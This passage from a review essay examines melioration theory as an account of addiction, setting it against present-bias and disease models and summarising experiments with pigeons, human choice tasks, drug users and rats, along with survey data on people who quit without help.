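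Herrnstein and Prelec had another explanation for some of the restraints people live under. Customs such as the nine-to-five working day or the single cocktail before supper limit choices that would otherwise go wrong. Other people can often see a bad habit more clearly than the person who has it, because they do not feel the pull of the immediate reward. This could explain why a spouse or doctor suggests disulfiram, but it explains less convincingly why a drinker living alone would ask for it.

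### Dividing the work between the theories

In *How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996), a commentary published alongside Heyman's article on local and global frames, Ainslie wrote that melioration was probably important in new addictions. But he argued that the theory needs bargaining between a person's present and future selves to explain why people who have learned to judge their choices as a whole do not easily act on that judgment. This seems right for addicts who make resolutions and break them. Heyman's account allows the frame to shift, but does not explain why someone who has considered their drinking as a whole would go back to considering one drink at a time.

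Ignorance plays a larger role in lasting addiction in O'Donoghue and Rabin's results, but it is a different kind of ignorance. They took the word "internalities" from the 1993 paper. The addicts in their model know exactly how a drug will affect them, but some don't foresee their own lack of self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared "naifs", who expect to keep to their plans, with "sophisticates", who know that they won't. They concluded that in realistic conditions, self-control problems are a plausible source of severely harmful addiction only when people are partly unaware of them.

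Naifs may put off quitting indefinitely because each day they believe they will quit soon, a belief sophisticates cannot rely on. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, expecting to give in later can make resisting now seem pointless, but it can also be a reason to abstain now, so that later temptations are easier to resist. When O'Donoghue and Rabin assumed that temptation is strongest in youth and fades with age, sophisticates were less likely to feel that addiction was inevitable. Naifs could start under the strong early temptation and never stop. Stressful events could lead anyone into addiction, but it severely harmed only naifs.

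This makes Ainslie's examples harder to interpret. A complete naif has no use for disulfiram, because they expect to stop without it. An addict who takes it must foresee some loss of control, but one who has already lost years to drinking probably underestimated how much control they would lose. O'Donoghue and Rabin thought that real people are partly naive and partly aware of their future self-control problems.

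A French survey provides some evidence on whether present bias makes habits persist. In *Hysteresis in Addictive Consumption Depends on Time Preferences* (2025, published in *Theory and Decision* in 2026), Massin, Nguyen-Van and colleagues looked for hysteresis, a change in behaviour that outlasts the event that caused it. They asked 1,038 adults about their smoking, drinking and leisure screen use before, during and after France's first Covid-19 lockdown.

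The participants also divided €40 between two dates a month apart, with a 20% bonus on whatever they left for the later date. They did this for two pairs of dates, one pair a month further off than the other, and some participants were paid according to their answers. Massin and colleagues classed people as present-biased if they took more money at the earlier date in the nearer pair than in the more distant pair.

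Changes in smoking, drinking and screen use during the lockdown tended to persist. Among smokers, an increase in smoking of one standard deviation during the lockdown was associated with an increase of about half a standard deviation in September 2021. The later increase was about 1.2 standard deviations for present-biased smokers and statistically indistinguishable from zero for future-biased smokers. The researchers found no such link between time preference and persistence for drinking or screen use.

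A temporary shock can have lasting effects on a meliorator, a rational addict or a present-biased chooser, so persistence alone does not distinguish the theories. The difference between smokers is more informative, and it favours an explanation involving present bias. But it rests on only 60 present-biased smokers and on people's memories of how much they had smoked more than a year earlier. The earliest payment in the money task was also delayed, so the researchers probably missed some present-biased people. For alcohol, Herrnstein and Prelec's most frequent example, the study found no sign that present bias made the changes last. Massin and colleagues suggested that this may be because most of the drinkers in their sample drank too little to be addicted.

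## Evidence from pigeons, students and drug users

Herrnstein and Prelec claimed that animals and people meliorate even when it leaves them worse off, and that people come to depend on drugs through melioration. Researchers have tested the general claim about choice far more thoroughly than the claim about addiction, because in a laboratory they can offer options whose returns depend on past choices in a known way.

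### Pigeons that gave up food

Heyman and Herrnstein ran one of the clearest tests in 1986. Pigeons chose between two sources that delivered food at irregular intervals. The first source's timer ran only while the bird was choosing that source. The second's ran all the time, and any food that came due waited for the bird's next visit. A bird could get the most food by spending most of its time on the first source and occasionally visiting the second to collect what was waiting.

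Herrnstein described two birds that began one stage of the experiment close to this policy because of the schedules they had just worked on. They spent a quarter or less of their time on the side with the continuous clock and got food at nearly the maximum rate. Over several weeks of daily sessions, both drifted towards that side until they were matching, and they lost more than a third of their food as a result. Lack of exposure to a better mix cannot explain this, because both birds had experienced one and moved away from it. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons got less food than they would have by choosing at random.

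Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, had argued that earlier tests of this kind overlooked the value of leisure. If one key delivers food based on elapsed time and the other based on the number of pecks, a bird that favours the timed key gets less food but may also do less work. They replaced the timer with a counter, so that each peck on one key counted towards food on both keys, while each peck on the other counted only towards food on that key. The pigeons favoured the key that advanced both counts, as maximization predicts.

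Herrnstein and colleagues interpreted the same result as falling between maximizing and melioration, because the birds favoured that key less than a maximizer would and more than a meliorator would. Leisure is a less likely explanation of the 1986 result, since food on both sides depended on time instead of the number of pecks. But the 1983 experiment shows that pigeons do not always get as far as the point where a meliorator would settle.

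### Two keys and a two-second wait

Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan gave people a task much like the earlier drinking example, in which the tempting option is always ahead and makes both options worse. Seventeen volunteers earned two cents each time they pressed either of two keys, and then had to wait before pressing again. If r is the share of key 1 among the last ten presses, the wait was

- 2 + 4r seconds after key 1;
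- 4 + 4r seconds after key 2.

Key 1 was always 2 seconds faster than key 2, but each press of it also added 0.4 seconds to ten waits, or 4 seconds in all. Someone who pressed only key 1 would therefore wait 6 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for someone who pressed only key 2, and would earn about two thirds as much.

After 100 practice trials, the volunteers had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. None maximized their earnings. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times in ten. Some people's choices showed no systematic change over several sessions. Herrnstein, who had tried the task himself, wrote that a two-second difference is hard to disregard, and that subjects sometimes sensed that their choices were affecting the waits but did not know how to interpret this.

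Advocates of rational choice told Herrnstein that the task was too confusing. He replied that few decisions in ordinary life are simpler. The objection still suggests a useful experiment, which is to test whether behaviour changes when the internality is easier or harder to see.

### The money machine

For their 1993 paper, Herrnstein and colleagues had students and other volunteers at Harvard and Chicago operate a "money machine" on a computer screen, pressing a left or right arrow to make a coin drop. In the first experiment, 64 people had 150 practice presses and 400 that counted. The value of each coin depended on how often the person had pressed each arrow recently, counting the last 6 presses for half the participants and the last 20 for the other half.

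The researchers scored people on a maximization index, which is 1 at the best mix and 0 at the mix that melioration predicts. The average was 0.81 when the last 6 presses mattered and 0.67 when the last 20 did. Pressing the arrows equally often would have scored about 0.45. Most people therefore came closer to maximizing than to meliorating, and they improved during the session. They did worse when the effects of each choice were spread over more presses.

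A second experiment, with 16 people, imitated the choice between hamburger and caviar. Here people came closer to melioration, especially those who began with the 20-press version, who averaged 0.73 on a similar index where 1 is the melioration point. The other conditions averaged about 0.5, which is hard to tell from guessing, since an even split would have scored about 0.4.

The third experiment compared saving time with earning money as temptations. One version repeated the two-key task. In another, the tempting arrow always paid 0.3 cents more than the other arrow but lowered the value of later coins from both arrows. In both versions, always choosing the tempting option cost people a third of their possible earnings. Yet they chose it almost 80% of the time when it saved them seconds, and only about 30% of the time when it paid them more. Coin values appeared on the screen as numbers,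 while people had to judge the delays themselves.

People may also have just been impatient. To check this, the researchers ran a version in which each coin that dropped was a loss. Impatience should have helped here, because choosing the quicker coin slowed all the later losses and so was better in the long run. People did slightly better when losing coins than when earning them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

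In the last experiment, three groups of 12 people did the two-key task with different instructions. One group got no hint, another was told that repeated choices might change the speed of payment, and the third was told exactly which choice sped up payment from both options and which slowed it down.

| Instructions | Share of choices that went to the tempting option | People close to the maximum |
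|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.86 | 0 of 12 |
| General hint | 0.73 | 1 of 12 |
| Explicit hint | 0.40 | 3 of 12 |

The figures come from the last third of the session. People with the general hint had chosen the tempting option less often earlier, 58% of the time, so their choices got worse with experience. When the researchers asked people why they had gone against the hint, some said they had not believed it, or had come to doubt it because of the results of their own choices. Several others described a sensible rule afterwards but had broken it on more than a quarter of the late trials, which resembles, on a small scale, the behaviour of an addict who knows better. The four researchers disagreed about whether these results pointed to a failure of understanding or of motivation.

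Together, the experiments suggest that people tend to meliorate when an internality is hard to detect, rather than as a fixed rule. This lends some support to applying melioration to drinking, whose effects are spread over far more than 20 choices. But drinkers have years to notice those effects and other people to point them out, while these volunteers had about an hour.

### Is it a clear rule, and is it a mistake?

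The rule of melioration leaves some things undefined. In the last of the 1993 experiments, some people made much the same overall mix of choices in very different sequences, so the theory may predict where behaviour settles without describing how it gets there. The rule also doesn't specify what counts as an option, which can change what it predicts. A person who treats "ten presses of key 2" as a single option, and compares it with ten presses of key 1, will choose key 2 and still be meliorating. Herrnstein and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the two keys as the options, but outside the laboratory people aren't given a list of options.

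Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as rational choice*, questioned whether melioration is irrational. Participants, unlike the experimenter, have to work out how their choices affect later returns, and the researchers argued that melioration can be a reasonable result of learning in an uncertain environment. Someone who has no reason to suspect that the keys affect one another does well to favour the faster one. This argument fits the group that got no hint. It explains the behaviour of the group that got explicit instructions less well, unless those people had good reason to distrust the instructions.

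Feedback does not always solve the problem either. Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, found that people kept meliorating even with feedback about their overall performance. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* (2018) reports an experiment with 141 Chinese undergraduates in which a record of recent choices and rewards alone did not help. Participants learned to make the best choice when the display showed each option's history separately, which made changes in its returns easier to see.

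Heyman noted that experimenters can get both pigeons and people to choose globally, but usually only with special arrangements, such as extra signals that show how one trial affects the next. He cited pigeon experiments by Heyman and Tanz (1995) and experiments by Kudadjie-Gyamfi and Rachlin (1996).

*High Level of Construal and Psychological Distance Reduce Melioration* tests Heyman's idea about frames more directly. In its task, button A paid as many coins as the number of times the person had pressed A in the last five trials, and button B always paid three more than A. Pressing only A therefore earned 5 coins a trial, while pressing only B earned 3. People meliorated less when the researchers led them to think more abstractly or from a greater psychological distance. This helps with the circularity in Heyman's account, because the researchers changed the frame instead of inferring it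 from what people chose.

### Do drug users meliorate more?

Heyman and Dunn (2002), in *Decision biases and persistent illicit drug use*, gave a task of this kind to 22 patients at a drug clinic and 21 local residents. The patients had used opiates or stimulants for an average of ten years, while the residents had rarely used illicit drugs. Every choice earned the same amount of money. One option led to a shorter wait before the next trial, and the other to a shorter average wait over the next two trials.

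The patients were more likely to choose the option that was better over one trial, and the residents the option that was better over two. The groups differed most when the immediate advantage was large. The disadvantage came on the next trial, so neglect of the distant future is unlikely to explain the difference.

The two groups also differed in education and IQ. According to a summary of Heyman's research grant on Grantome, these differences were less strongly related to people's choices than drug history was. But the experiment cannot show whether local choosers are more likely to become addicted or ten years of drug use makes people choose more locally.

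*Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles* reports that abstinent heroin users and their unaffected siblings both procrastinated more and took more risks than unrelated people. Only the users scored lower on careful decision-making. Some differences may therefore run in families, and others may result from heroin. The study did not test melioration, so it does not show whether the difference Heyman and Dunn found runs in families or results from drug use.

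### Rats that preferred saccharin

If taking a drug makes people worse at choosing or makes the drug more attractive, heavy exposure should change what an animal prefers. Robinson, Kolb and their colleagues had found that rats that gave themselves cocaine for about three weeks developed changes in brain regions involved in reward and planning. They called these changes a "recipe for addiction". Heyman objected that they had never tested whether the rats came to want cocaine more.

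Lenoir, Ahmed and their colleagues ran such a test. By Heyman's account, their rats took three to four times as much cocaine a day as Robinson's, then chose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. They usually chose saccharin more than 75% of the time, before and after weeks of heavy use. When the researchers made saccharin slower to arrive or harder to earn, the rats chose cocaine more often, but never more than half the time.

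The rats still responded to costs and delays, which counts against the idea that cocaine had made their choices compulsive. The experiment is less informative about melioration, since it did not include the kind of internality the theory needs. One result is slightly at odds with the primrose path account. Herrnstein had suggested that the brain changes behind tolerance might also make other pleasures less enjoyable, but saccharin did not seem to lose more of its appeal than cocaine did. If drug use undermines the alternatives, it may do so mostly by making people lose jobs and relationships, an effect that an experiment on caged rats could not show.

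### Quitting without help

The best evidence on how long addiction lasts comes from a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Interviewers asked people who had ever been dependent on a drug when their symptoms began and ended. Heyman fitted curves to the results, which Lopez-Quintero and colleagues had published in 2011, and found that the chance of quitting hardly depended on how long someone had been addicted. He estimated that among people still dependent, roughly 16% of cocaine users, 12% of marijuana users and 5% of drinkers quit each year. Half of the cocaine users had quit within about 4 years, half of the marijuana users within about 6 and half of the drinkers within about 16.

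Most did this without professional help. Only 16% of those currently dependent were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. In other studies, former addicts commonly said they had quit because of money, fear of arrest or the wish to be a better parent. Heyman argued that addiction had come to look like a lifelong condition because, until the mid-1970s, nearly all research followed people who had been in treatment, many of them with long arrest records and poor job prospects.

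Surveys can miss addicts who have died or who avoid interviewers, and some people who have stopped will relapse. Heyman considered these problems and concluded they were too small to change the overall findings.

He also drew the stronger conclusion that drug use does not damage people's ability to stop. If it did, he reasoned, those with more years of use would quit less often, but the rate of quitting was steady. This does not quite follow, because people also get older during their years of addiction, and age may bring reasons to quit that offset any damage. A steady rate for the group also does not imply that each person's chance of quitting stays the same. Those who find it easiest to stop will leave the group first, which on its own would make the group's rate fall.

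That so many addicts quit without help fits the theory of melioration, which treats them as people who can still respond to the value of their options. But it is also a problem for the theory, because a daily drinker with the first set of values in the earlier example never stops while those values stay the same. Melioration explains how such a person came to drink every day, but something else has to make them quit.

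Better alternatives could lead someone to quit, just as a large enough bonus for sober evenings could. If a new relationship adds 3.5 to the value of every sober evening in that example, the daily drinker stops. Ten evenings later, a sober evening is worth 11.5 and a drinking evening is worth 10. The person will stay sober as long as the relationship keeps adding more than 2.

A change of frame, in which the person begins to compare whole ways of life, could also lead them to quit, even if the alternatives stayed the same. The reasons people give for quitting fit both explanations. A father who quits for his children may enjoy his evenings with them more than he used to, or he may have started thinking about what kind of father he is. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a rational addict might quit for the same reasons.

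### Relative value and the disease model

Recent research has concentrated on the alternatives to drugs. Acuff, MacKillop and Murphy (2023), in *A contextualized reinforcer pathology approach to addiction*, argued that the primrose path model leaves out how much people differ in their access to drugs and to other rewards. In one experiment they describe, drinkers chose between alcohol and money. They took alcohol 42% of the time when the alternative was 2 cents and 29% when it was 10 cents, and they took it more often when the money was delayed by weeks.

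Acuff and colleagues also discuss contingency management, a treatment that pays people for verified abstinence and works particularly well in the short term. A meliorator would respond this way, since sobriety is the better option only while the payments continue.

*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) reviewed 27 studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward. In all 27, the more dependent people chose the drug more often. It weakens this evidence that most of the studies measured dependence largely by how often people used the drug, and that many of the participants were students.

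Hogarth and Field also describe four studies that tested whether more dependent users respond less when choosing the drug has greater drawbacks, as they should if addiction is a compulsion. Three found no difference, and the fourth found that more dependent users responded more. But other experiments found that dependent people may respond less to drawbacks that come later, such as having responsibilities the next day. Melioration and steep discounting both predict this. Hogarth and Field knew of no study that had followed people through unaided recovery and measured how the value of the drug and its alternatives changed.

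Supporters of the disease model can accept much of this and still think the theory is incomplete. In *Control versus causation of addiction*, a commentary on Heyman's work, Berridge and Robinson agreed that he had explained useful ways to control drug use, but doubted that immediate reward and clouded judgement explain why people relapse. Showing that incentives can stop a behaviour does not establish what caused it.

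Others reject the idea that addiction must be either a choice or a disease. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* (2013) suggests that compulsion may consist of decisions that repeatedly go wrong because an automatic response to drug cues has become so entrenched that it overrides what the person values. Such an addict could still respond to a large enough incentive. Heyman's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that addicts cannot stop than against the claim that drug use has made stopping harder.

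A minority of people fit the older picture of a chronic illness. In the American survey, about 5% of those who had been dependent on cocaine were still dependent well into their 40s, and more than 15% of alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their 60s. Their alternatives may never have improved enough to compete with the drug, or the drug may have done lasting harm to their ability to choose. The remission figures are compatible with both explanations.
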